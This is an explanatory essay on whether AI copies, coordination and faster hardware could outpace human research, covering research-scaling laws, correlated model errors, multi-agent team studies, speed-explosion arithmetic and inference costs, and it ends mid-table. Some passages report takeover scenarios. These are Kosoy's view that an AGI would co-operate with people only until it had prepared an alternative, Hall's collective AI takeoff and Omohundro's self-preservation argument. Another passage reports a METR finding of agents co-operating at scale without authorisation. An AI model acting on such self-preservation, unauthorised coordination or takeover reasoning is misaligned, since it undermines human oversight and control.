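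Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Sotala cites, gives the limit for a single job. If n workers can share a fraction f of the job and the rest must be done in sequence, they finish it

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one worker. When f is 90%, 10,000 workers are just under 10 times as fast, and a million are hardly faster than that. But a larger workforce can take on a larger job in the same time. Sotala notes John Gustafson's observation that, in practice, the part that can be shared is usually the part that grows. A thousand copies might take as long as one to write a report on a drug, yet base it on a thousand times as many patient records.

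### Estimates of λ

Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average exponent of about 0.2 in their meta-analysis of published estimates, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. At that value, 10,000 times the effort makes research only about six times as fast. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured effort by labour, which is the better comparison for copied workers. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not be typical of all the results researchers obtained.

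Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to American productivity from 1948 to 2014 and estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Two standard errors either way give a range from below zero to almost 3, so the data are compatible with extra researchers adding nothing and with researchers making one another much more productive. The estimate is imprecise because productivity and the number of researchers rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are only about as useful for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations.

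Estimates for software are no more certain. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation by AI, uses λ = 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. The table shows how much these differences matter.

| λ | Speed of research with 100 workers | With 10,000 workers | With 1,000,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
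| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 40 times | 250 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

### Would copies scale better than people?

All these estimates come from human research, and Yudkowsky thinks that adding more people to a project helps unusually little. It seems to him that science advanced about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, despite the later period having vastly more scientists. He concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra staff.

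Yudkowsky considers several explanations. Problems may be getting harder at about the rate at which fields add scientists, or science may consist largely of steps that must be done in sequence. On either view, AIs that spread onto more machines would do little better than people. He finds it more plausible that human institutions are the cause. For instance, scientists may cling to old theories until they retire, or an organisation may let only a few people do important work. An AI running on more hardware need not have these problems. Yudkowsky admits that the sociology of science is not his field, and his comparison of the two periods is an impression rather than a measurement.

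Yudkowsky's best-known example is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Several strong young players advised the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that AIs would have done better because they could have copied the strongest player's skill to everyone else. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, which substantially weakens the evidence.

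A better argument that copies have a higher λ concerns recruitment. A growing field may have to hire people who are less able than those already in it, which Erdil and colleagues mention as a difficulty in measuring research effort. Some of the apparent loss from adding people may therefore be a loss of average ability, which adding copies of an AI avoids because every copy is equally able.

Copying adds researchers without adding the other things that research needs. Research on AI itself, for example, needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Running more AI researchers on the same chips leaves less computing power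 for experiments, which limits what the extra researchers can do if experiments are essential. The evidence on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments is inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues add that human labour could remain a bottleneck if AIs can do only some parts of the work, for example because they lack the judgement to choose good research questions.

### Many attempts at one problem

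Copies can also all try the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a type of programming problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a chance of more than 99.99% in 1,000. This is a large gain from a weak worker, but it is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. It is easy to pick out a program that passes thorough tests or a proof that a computer can verify, but not a good business plan.

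When nobody can check the answers, copies might vote, but the result depends on how their mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers 20% of the time. A vote among 10,000 copies would almost certainly choose the most common wrong answer. If the answers could be checked reliably, ten attempts would be enough to find the right one 97% of the time.

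Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that when language models answer at random from their own probabilities, their mistakes often cluster on particular wrong options. Bradley also found that wrong answers are systematically correlated from one model to another.

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is above zero. If a problem requires an idea that the model never has, p is zero and even a million copies will fail.

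### The same mistakes

Hanson warned in 1994 that a large family of copies might lack diversity of thought and do badly in work that depends on creativity. He thought uniformity could be an advantage in other trades, because clients would know what to expect from every copy.

Current language models make similar mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different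 makers and designs, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as models improve.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for AIs to check one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A copy reviewing another copy's work is likely to have the same weakness in an extreme form. Varying the instructions or the amount of randomness may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite research on computer code in which neither change made a single model's output noticeably more diverse.

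*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the result almost unchanged.

It is possible to convert these correlations into numbers of useful opinions. If N forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

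N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. At ρ = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million are worth 1.3. A million people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth five. Copies of one model would probably be at least as closely correlated as models from three competing companies, so a large population of copies adds very little to a judgement that all of them can make from the same information.

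Being identical matters less when the copies work on different tasks. Ten thousand copies that each test a different chemical do not duplicate one another's work, although they may all overlook the same type of flaw.

### Throughput at a fixed level of skill

Companies already run AI workers in large numbers. In 2026 about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, were working at once on Anthropic's main internal research platform. They would have outnumbered a laboratory's 1,000 scientists by 30 to one. If each agent had matched a human researcher, their research would have gone 5.5 times as fast as the laboratory's at λ = 0.5, and twice as fast at λ = 0.2. A low λ slows both groups, so copies can overtake a human organisation even when extra workers add little, but only by a small margin.

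Passing humanity as a whole takes many more copies. Suppose ten million people do research. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run at most 400 million minds at 10¹⁴ operations per second each, or 40 for every human researcher. On the same assumptions, research by these AIs would go 6.3 times as fast as human research at λ = 0.5 and about twice as fast at λ = 0.2. If a mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the chips could run at most 400,000 minds. Added to the human researchers, these would speed up research by about 2% at λ = 0.5 and less than 1% at λ = 0.2.

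The case for copying is stronger for work that needs no new ideas, which includes much valuable work. A thousand copies of a competent accountant can do roughly a thousand times as many tax returns, and the same is true of translating documents or searching software for known types of flaw. The original could have done all of this work itself with enough time.

Hanson argued in 2008 that this would be enough to transform the economy. He noted that growth had become 60 to 250 times as fast after the inventions of farming and industry, and suggested that another change of that size would make the world economy double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. Machines would only have to match people at most important mental tasks. But his forecast also relies on computers continuing to become cheaper and better. He estimated that copying by itself, which lets employers create and retire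 workers as they need them, could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", so that the world economy would double every four to seven and a half years.

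## Coordination: groups of AIs that work together better than people do

The output of a thousand copies depends partly on how well they work together. In his 2012 survey, Sotala describes three ways besides copying that digital minds might co-operate better than people do. They might all pursue one goal, misunderstand one another less, and pass on any skill one of them has learned.

### One goal for the whole group

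People who work in a group also have interests of their own. Olson showed in 1965 that large groups of rational, selfish people find it hard to work together even for something they all want. The difficulty arises with public goods, which benefit everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to provide them. One person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

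Suppose that a contribution costs one member c and produces a total benefit b, which n members share equally. A selfish member contributes only if

b/n > c,

while a member who cares only about the group contributes whenever b > c. If c is $10 and b is $1,000, selfish members contribute in a group of 50, where each gets back $20, but not in a group of 1,000, where each gets back $1. A thousand minds with one shared goal would all contribute, and the group would be $990,000 better off.

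Sotala gives the example of lobbying. A large company may pay to lobby for a law that helps its whole industry, because its own share of the benefit covers the cost. Smaller companies free-ride, so the industry spends less on lobbying than would be best for it. Human groups reduce free-riding with contracts, supervision and penalties, all of which use resources. Minds without self-interest would not need them, though Sotala doesn't estimate how much this would save.

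A copy of a selfish person is another selfish person, who wants to keep her own computer running. Sotala accepts that uploads might co-operate no better than people do now, in which case a fall in wages caused by copying would leave them poor. He also cites Omohundro's argument that almost any agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can work towards its goals only while it exists. But this reason is much weaker for an agent with many copies that share its goals, since the loss of one copy hardly affects the outcome.

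Shulman suggested in 2010 that uploads could come to see themselves in this way. An upload might accept its own deletion as long as other copies of it survived. Such copies would form what he called a "superorganism", whose members would make large sacrifices for one another and might use psychological techniques to strengthen the bond. This is speculative, since nobody has made an upload, and a person who accepted the idea in advance might change her mind when she was about to be deleted.

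### Fewer misunderstandings and shared skills

Sotala traces many misunderstandings to people using the same word for slightly different concepts. Copies of one mind would have very similar concepts and so should understand one another more easily. Minds that differed could use a special mental module to simulate how various listeners would interpret a message, then add whatever was needed to rule out the wrong interpretations. Digital minds might also exchange information much faster than people, who can only listen or read so fast before they stop understanding.

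Sotala and Valpola took this much further in 2012 and considered whether separate minds could merge. They imagined brain implants, or "exocortices", that would gradually take over the work of the cortex, and minds that would connect and exchange thoughts directly until they more or less became one. Merging is even more speculative than superorganisms, but if it were possible, members of a group would no longer need to put their thoughts into words for one another.

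The third gain is less time spent on training. If 1,000 people each need a skill that takes five years to learn, they spend 5,000 years in total learning it. If a digital mind could store the skill in a self-contained module, one mind could spend five years learning it and give the module to the other 999. Sotala cites an extreme case from Bostrom, in which a whole population relies on a very small number of modules for nearly all its skills. Sharing modules, unlike copying whole workers, would also let minds combine what they had learned separately.

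Transferring individual skills between AIs works only if those skills can be separated from the rest of the mind. In the neural networks behind current AI, the same connections usually serve many skills, so it is hard to extract one and insert it into another network. But AI agents can pass on some of what they learn in writing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that tried a faulty software tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's instructions. Later agents that used the new instructions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

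### One AI or a community

In their 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI could outgrow everyone else or would need a large community around it. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its own tools to make better tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries.

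Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart realised in 1962 that computers could help people to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having become radically more productive. Hanson thought the team fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better.

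He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor can pull ahead. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if competitors need supplies from one another, follow shared standards or can easily copy one another's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought that this and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

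The disagreement is largely about whether an AI could produce the thousands of small insights by itself, in which case it would have little need of a community. Otherwise, it would have to buy or copy what others had discovered, and those others would advance along with it.

In *Reflections on Intelligence*, which Sotala discusses at length in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Magnus Vinding argues that humans owe their power to their community. Thirty people without any inherited knowledge or tools would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Humans are different because they can accumulate information, especially through language, and because millions of them cooperate in using it, whereas no single person could make even a pencil. Vinding therefore expects an AI with the intelligence of one person to be far weaker than human society and to gain most by trading with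 it peacefully.

J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument from economics. While one AI improves itself, the rest of the economy is also finding improvements, so the AI should concentrate on what it does best and buy everything else. But Hall thought AIs might eventually trade mainly with one another. They would share insights faster among themselves than with people, which could lead to a collective takeoff.

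Sotala illustrates the incentive to avoid dealing with people with a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. Waiting for another digital mind to do a task might feel like an hour to it, while waiting for a human to do the same task would feel like a month and a half. But this incentive depends on faster thinking, not on better co-operation. AIs that thought at human speed might still prefer partners who misunderstood them less, but they would have much less reason to stop dealing with people.

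Hall's scenario begins with AIs equivalent to 30,000 humans and ends a decade later with the equivalent of about 5 billion. That is growth by a factor of

5,000,000,000 / 30,000 ≈ 167,000,

or about 17.35 doublings. Ten years have 120 months, so the community doubles every 6.9 months and grows 3.3-fold each year. For comparison, ten years of tripling, the rate of 2025, would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 59,000, roughly a third of what Hall's scenario requires if the software stays the same. The growth is therefore not absurdly fast, but it would come mostly from adding hardware and copies. Co-operation would determine how much the larger community could achieve.

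Physical work would also slow the community down. Sotala acknowledges that trading with fast minds is an advantage only for mental tasks, and that an AI needing something manufactured might as well order it from people. A reader of his post replied that manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and might stretch it over several decades if progress required many physical experiments.

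Another reader, Vadim Kosoy, doubted that human society was such a difficult rival. Its abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because people have trouble communicating and coordinating. Even the first AGI, meanwhile, could draw on all recorded human knowledge. Kosoy thought that a single AGI might therefore surpass humanity as a whole, and that any initial co-operation with people would last only until it had prepared a better alternative.

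### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Vinding answers the point about recorded knowledge by arguing that most of what people do in the economy is not written down. Workers on an oil rig know how to turn its knobs and handles, and people know how to read one another's faces, but they couldn't fully explain how they do it. Nobody can deduce such tacit knowledge from a few principles. Newcomers learn it by trial and error, so AIs trying to run the economy would depend on people for a long time.

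Sotala finds this compelling but thinks that progress in AI has weakened it. Tacit knowledge consists largely of recognising patterns, which AI had become good at. Computers already recognised faces better than people did, and the AI company DeepMind had made power use at Google's heavily optimised data centres 15% more efficient. Such learning took a lot of data, and Sotala quotes a rule of thumb of at least 10 million labelled examples for human-level performance. But he expected businesses to install more sensors to collect the data, and to reorganise their work to suit the AI. Amazon, for example, already arranged goods in its warehouses by a logic that made little sense to people, with software directing the workers. AIs would never have to learn the old tacit knowledge, because these changes would make it obsolete.

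This is a good reply for places that a company can fill with sensors and rebuild, but it is weaker for jobs where data are scarce or mistakes are expensive. It also depends on Sotala's assumption that automation would continue for several decades before AGI arrived. If AGI comes sooner, businesses will have had less time to reorganise, and more of the necessary knowledge will still be in people's heads.

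### Companies and states

Bach's objection that companies and governments are already superhuman agents is stronger if capability lies in large groups. Sotala replied in part that such organisations cannot speed up their members' thinking and that factions can capture them. Sotala added that procedures such as peer review can correct some individual biases, but that group work can also introduce new ones, such as groupthink.

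A shared goal would keep factions from taking over a group of AIs, since no faction would want anything different. It would not prevent groupthink, and copies that tend to make the same mistakes might be more prone to it than people are. AI teams may also lose efficiency as they grow. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares their growth with that of companies, which at first benefit from their size and later lose efficiency because of it. If AI teams follow the same pattern, Bach's comparison is closer than Sotala suggests.

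### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can now test some of this with language models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of task, model and team design. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied correlated errors.) They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total amount of computation. They tried four designs:

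- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides up the work and checks it.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others also send messages to one another.

The table shows results for the first three designs as percentage changes from the success rate of a single agent.

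| Task | Success rate of one agent | Independent team | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

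On a sixth test, of command-line tasks, independent teams did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Across all the tests and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

Teams did well at financial analysis because it divides naturally into parts. One agent could study the news about a merger while others read the official filings and assessed the effect on operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into position and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third was necessary. The team spent much of its computation on messages about a three-step task.

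Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because little room for improvement remains. If this is right, better models will reduce the value of teamwork on any given task, though developers can still move on to harder tasks. The evidence for the threshold is mixed. The threshold correctly predicted the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the last two benchmarks, but the researchers calculate it partly from an estimated team-size effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Decentralised teams also outperformed single agents on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, well above the threshold.

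Communication was expensive. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning per task. Independent teams took 58% more turns, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n, with

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Ten agents sharing a task would therefore need about 157 turns in total. Each would take more than twice as many turns as an agent doing the whole task alone. Kim and colleagues found that when total computation was fixed, agents in teams of more than three or four had too little left for their own reasoning.

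In tests of teams of up to nine agents, one model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar size for teams that develop applications, where computation per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. This figure does not measure the quality of the applications. Much larger groups can also co-operate. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a test had co-operated on a large scale without authorisation.

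### Where teams gain and where they fail

Anthropic reports a much larger benefit. Its research system has a lead agent that plans a search and creates other agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. On an internal test, a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. For example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

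Unlike Kim and colleagues, however, Anthropic did not hold computation constant. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of web searching, the number of tokens accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit probably came from doing more work in parallel, which copying provides, and not from working together unusually well.

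Early versions of the system also divided work badly. The lead agent sometimes created 50 other agents for a simple question. In another case, it gave agents vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, and one studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others did the same research on current supply chains. Anthropic reduced these problems by giving the lead agent detailed instructions on how to delegate, but considered teams a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, including most programming.

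Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 records of teams of AI agents at work in seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure. Poor system design, such as unclear roles, accounted for 44.2% of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and inadequate checking of results for 23.5%. Redesigning some of the teams improved their results by at most 15.6%. Newer models may do better, since these teams used models from 2025 or earlier.

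Two papers from 2026 describe the failures in more detail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* reports four kinds of error that arise when one agent hands work to another. Information may be missing or garbled, the agents may interpret the same expression differently, or the receiving agent may be unable to do the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence reached a confident answer because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

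These results matter for Sotala's argument because the agents already had some of the advantages he describes. Each team had a single task, so its members had no private interests to pursue, and in most of the experiments by Kim and colleagues they were also copies of one model. They still duplicated work and misunderstood one another, probably mainly because each agent had seen different things and had to summarise them for the others. Shared goals and concepts do not remove the need to pass on that information.

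More bandwidth might help AI teams work together better. The agents in these experiments communicated in text, which is slow and leaves out much of what the sender has worked out. Kim and colleagues note that models may eventually exchange their internal activity directly, which could change how communication overhead grows with team size. This would be a modest version of Sotala and Valpola's merging of minds. The present experiments therefore show the limits of teams that communicate in text, but provide little evidence about digital minds that could share their thoughts.

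### Better co-operation and the number of workers

Better co-operation would raise λ, the exponent that sets how much faster research goes with more workers, so λ gives a rough idea of how much better co-operation could speed up research. None of these experiments measures λ, but suppose it is 0.5 for people and 0.6 for AIs of equal ability and speed. A group of N AIs would then do research N^0.1 times as fast as a group of N people.

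| Workers in each group | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 10 | 1.3 times as fast |
| 1,000 | 2 times as fast |
| 10,000,000 | 5 times as fast |

On these assumptions, a thousand AIs could outpace a laboratory of a thousand scientists through co-operation alone, and ten million AIs could outpace all human researchers if there were also ten million human researchers. But creating ten million AIs would first require copying and enough hardware to run them. A lone AI would have no other AIs to share its goals, thoughts or skills with, though it might still use its skill in communication to work better with people.

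## Speed: thinking faster, and machines that design faster machines

### Serial speed and parallel power

A faster computer can help a mind by raising its serial speed, so that one train of thought advances faster, or by adding parallel power, so that more trains of thought run side by side. A mind with twice a person's serial speed would experience two seconds for every second on the clock. Sotala expects this to matter most when a decision is urgent, but small advantages also add up. In his example, a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time each year.

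Brains do a great deal in parallel but are very slow at sequential steps. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about 100 sequential steps, although billions of neurons may take part. He also imagines a conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds. It would contain about 10¹² remarks, while a single processor of 2013 performed about 10¹⁴ sequential operations in a day. An operation on a chip is far simpler than a remark, so these numbers don't measure how much faster a digital mind would think.

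Extra processors raise serial speed only if the work can be divided among them, so Amdahl's law applies to them as it does to workers. If 99% of the computation behind a thought can be shared, a thousand processors make the thought 91 times as fast, and a million make it just under 100 times as fast. Gustafson's point about larger jobs also applies. Sotala suggests that extra processors might work like a larger working memory for a mind, which could then follow more lines of thought and consider more facts before deciding. He points out that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species.

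Such a mind would be smarter rather than faster. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this distinction in *The Singularity* (2010), where he assumes that a mind that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. Under this assumption, a speed advantage never lets a mind have a thought that a person could not also have, given enough time.

### Two years, one year, six months

According to Chalmers, Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion, in which machines design their own faster hardware, in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience them. AIs that start at human speed need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

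2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many generations would fit into those four years. Chalmers doesn't believe this could happen, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. But he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so speed could still increase greatly before reaching them. Ten doublings would give 1,024 times human speed.

The argument depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each one takes 50% more thought than the last, the series adds up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, every generation lasts two years and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

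Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, although they would work particularly well together. His example combines them, with each generation of machines twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last.

### Waiting for the factory

Yudkowsky's series counts only the time spent on research. Somebody also has to make the chips. If manufacturing adds half a year to every generation, the time needed for n generations is

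T(n) = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/2 years.

The first part never exceeds four years, but the second grows without limit, so speed no longer becomes infinite by a fixed date. After a few generations, design takes almost no time and speed doubles about every six months. This growth is still extremely fast, but it is exponential. With a delay of two years, speed doubles about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law.

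| Speed compared with a person | Time if chips appear instantly | With half a year of manufacturing | With two years of manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 8 times | 3.5 years | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| 32 times | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 13.9 years |
| 1,024 times | 4 years | 9 years | 24 years |
| 1 million times | 4 years | 14 years | 44 years |

Half a year would be a short time to produce a new chip, because advanced chips spend months passing through an existing factory and early samples often have faults that the designers must correct. A new factory usually takes years to build.

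Very fast designers might partly make up for the delay. AIs waiting half a year for the tenth generation would already be thinking 512 times as fast as people, so the wait would give them 256 years of thought, which they could use to plan a much larger improvement than one doubling. Growth might then be faster than exponential for a while, but they would eventually have to test their ideas on real chips.

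Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that dependence on people limits how fast a speed explosion can go, so a rapid one requires machines to take over most of the manufacturing process. They add that this may already have happened by the time somebody builds AGI. Most of the speedup would come late in automation, because eliminating everything but the human work only doubles a process's speed if that work takes half of the original time, but makes it 100 times as fast if the work takes 1%. The last few steps could therefore surprise outsiders who had watched decades of partial automation bring modest gains.

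Automation removes the time spent waiting for people, but the remaining physical steps still take time. A machine must deposit, etch and inspect one layer of a chip after another, however fast its controller runs.

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster hardware to be a key factor. He thought an AI that could improve its own program or spread to existing computers would have little reason to wait for a chip factory, which he compared to an investment with a very low interest rate. He also noted that the serial speed of processors had barely increased since 2004.

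Newer chips have made language models somewhat faster. In *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Erdil calculated that each of three successive generations of Nvidia chips could run the same model about 25% faster than the one before, at a given cost per unit of text. If each two years of research made AIs 25% faster instead of 100%, Yudkowsky's series would add up to ten years instead of four. If each generation also took half a year to manufacture, speed would eventually grow by about 56% a year.

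### What limits a language model's speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, chips must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them, layer by layer. Dividing this work among more chips gives each chip less to do, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer with more chips.

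Erdil starts with a simple formula for this trade-off. Applied to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on n H100 chips, it comes to

milliseconds per token = 0.64 × (√n − 1) + 42.4/n.

The first part is communication and the second is reading from memory. Eight chips produce about 155 tokens a second, and 26 chips produce the maximum of 234. With 104 chips, the speed drops back to about 159 because communication takes up most of the time. A better network layout would reduce this drop, but at some point adding another chip would still stop helping.

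Erdil notes that without these delays, each doubling of the cost per token could in principle quadruple the speed, indefinitely. His more detailed calculation includes the delays and gives maximum speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second for five well-known models, all on H100s. These speeds already assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This can cut the time per token by about half.

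Specialised hardware speeds up AI models less than its specifications suggest. Groq's chips can read memory up to 24 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, but in 2024 they ran models only two to three times as fast as the quickest service on Nvidia chips.

Larger models are also slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large runs at a tenth of the speed. The rule applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer designs use only a fraction of them, so they lose less speed as they grow. Still, developers who make a model more capable by enlarging it will usually give up some speed.

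### Models compared with people

Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide*, a commercial guide for programmers, puts the normal speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at about 61 tokens a second. If a token is three-quarters of an English word, this is about 46 words a second, or 18 times as fast as a person who speaks 150 words a minute. The ratio may be closer to 14, because Opus 4.7 divides text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier versions.

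Writing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to answer a question that a person answers at a glance, but draft in a minute a document that would take a person a day. A model's speed relative to a person's therefore varies from task to task. The first AGI also would not have to be fast. Yudkowsky considers an AI that already uses a large share of the world's computers and still thinks more slowly than people. Such an AI would be hard to speed up without better algorithms, although it would presumably do arithmetic much faster than a person.

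These limits also make the most extreme forecasts look doubtful for current technology. If human thought runs at roughly the pace of speech, a language model would have to produce a token every three nanoseconds to match Sotala's 25 years of thought in eight seconds. In that time, light travels about a metre and a modern chip completes only a handful of steps. Some future machine might work completely differently, but adding more of today's chips would not be enough.

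### The price of speed

Customers can now buy speed separately from capability. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the output speed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes the same maximum increase for GPT-5.6 Sol. The full increase would raise the commercial guide's figure for Opus 4.7 to about 150 tokens a second, within the range of maximum speeds that Erdil calculated for older models.

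In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude*. A million tokens of output cost $150 instead of $25. Because the fast version also produced 2.5 times as many tokens per hour, running it for an hour cost 15 times as much. For the same money, a customer could have run 15 copies at normal speed.

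Whether one fast copy or fifteen ordinary copies would do more research depends on λ, the exponent for extra workers. If research speeds up in proportion to thinking, the fast copy works 2.5 times as fast as one ordinary copy. Fifteen ordinary copies match that if λ is 0.34 and do more if it is higher. Published estimates of λ fall on both sides of 0.34.

Speed has since become cheaper. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for the fast version of Opus 4.8 and $40 for the fast version of Opus 5.5. If the normal price of Opus 4.8 was still $25, one fast copy cost as much to run as five ordinary ones, and speed was the better choice for any λ below 0.57.

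Many customers will pay a large premium for speed. Erdil could reproduce the speeds that companies chose to offer in 2024 only by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Much of this demand probably comes from people who don't want to wait. The version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* written for users of its programming tool recommends the service for interactive work such as live debugging, and normal speed for long tasks that the model does alone. An AI doing months of independent research would be a different kind of customer, so these prices are weak evidence of what speed would be worth to it.

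### A company with fifty years in one

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AIs did it. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI developer. SlowCorp has to do a year's work in a week, with fewer and weaker researchers. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and many more researchers, all excellent. It represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person.

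| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
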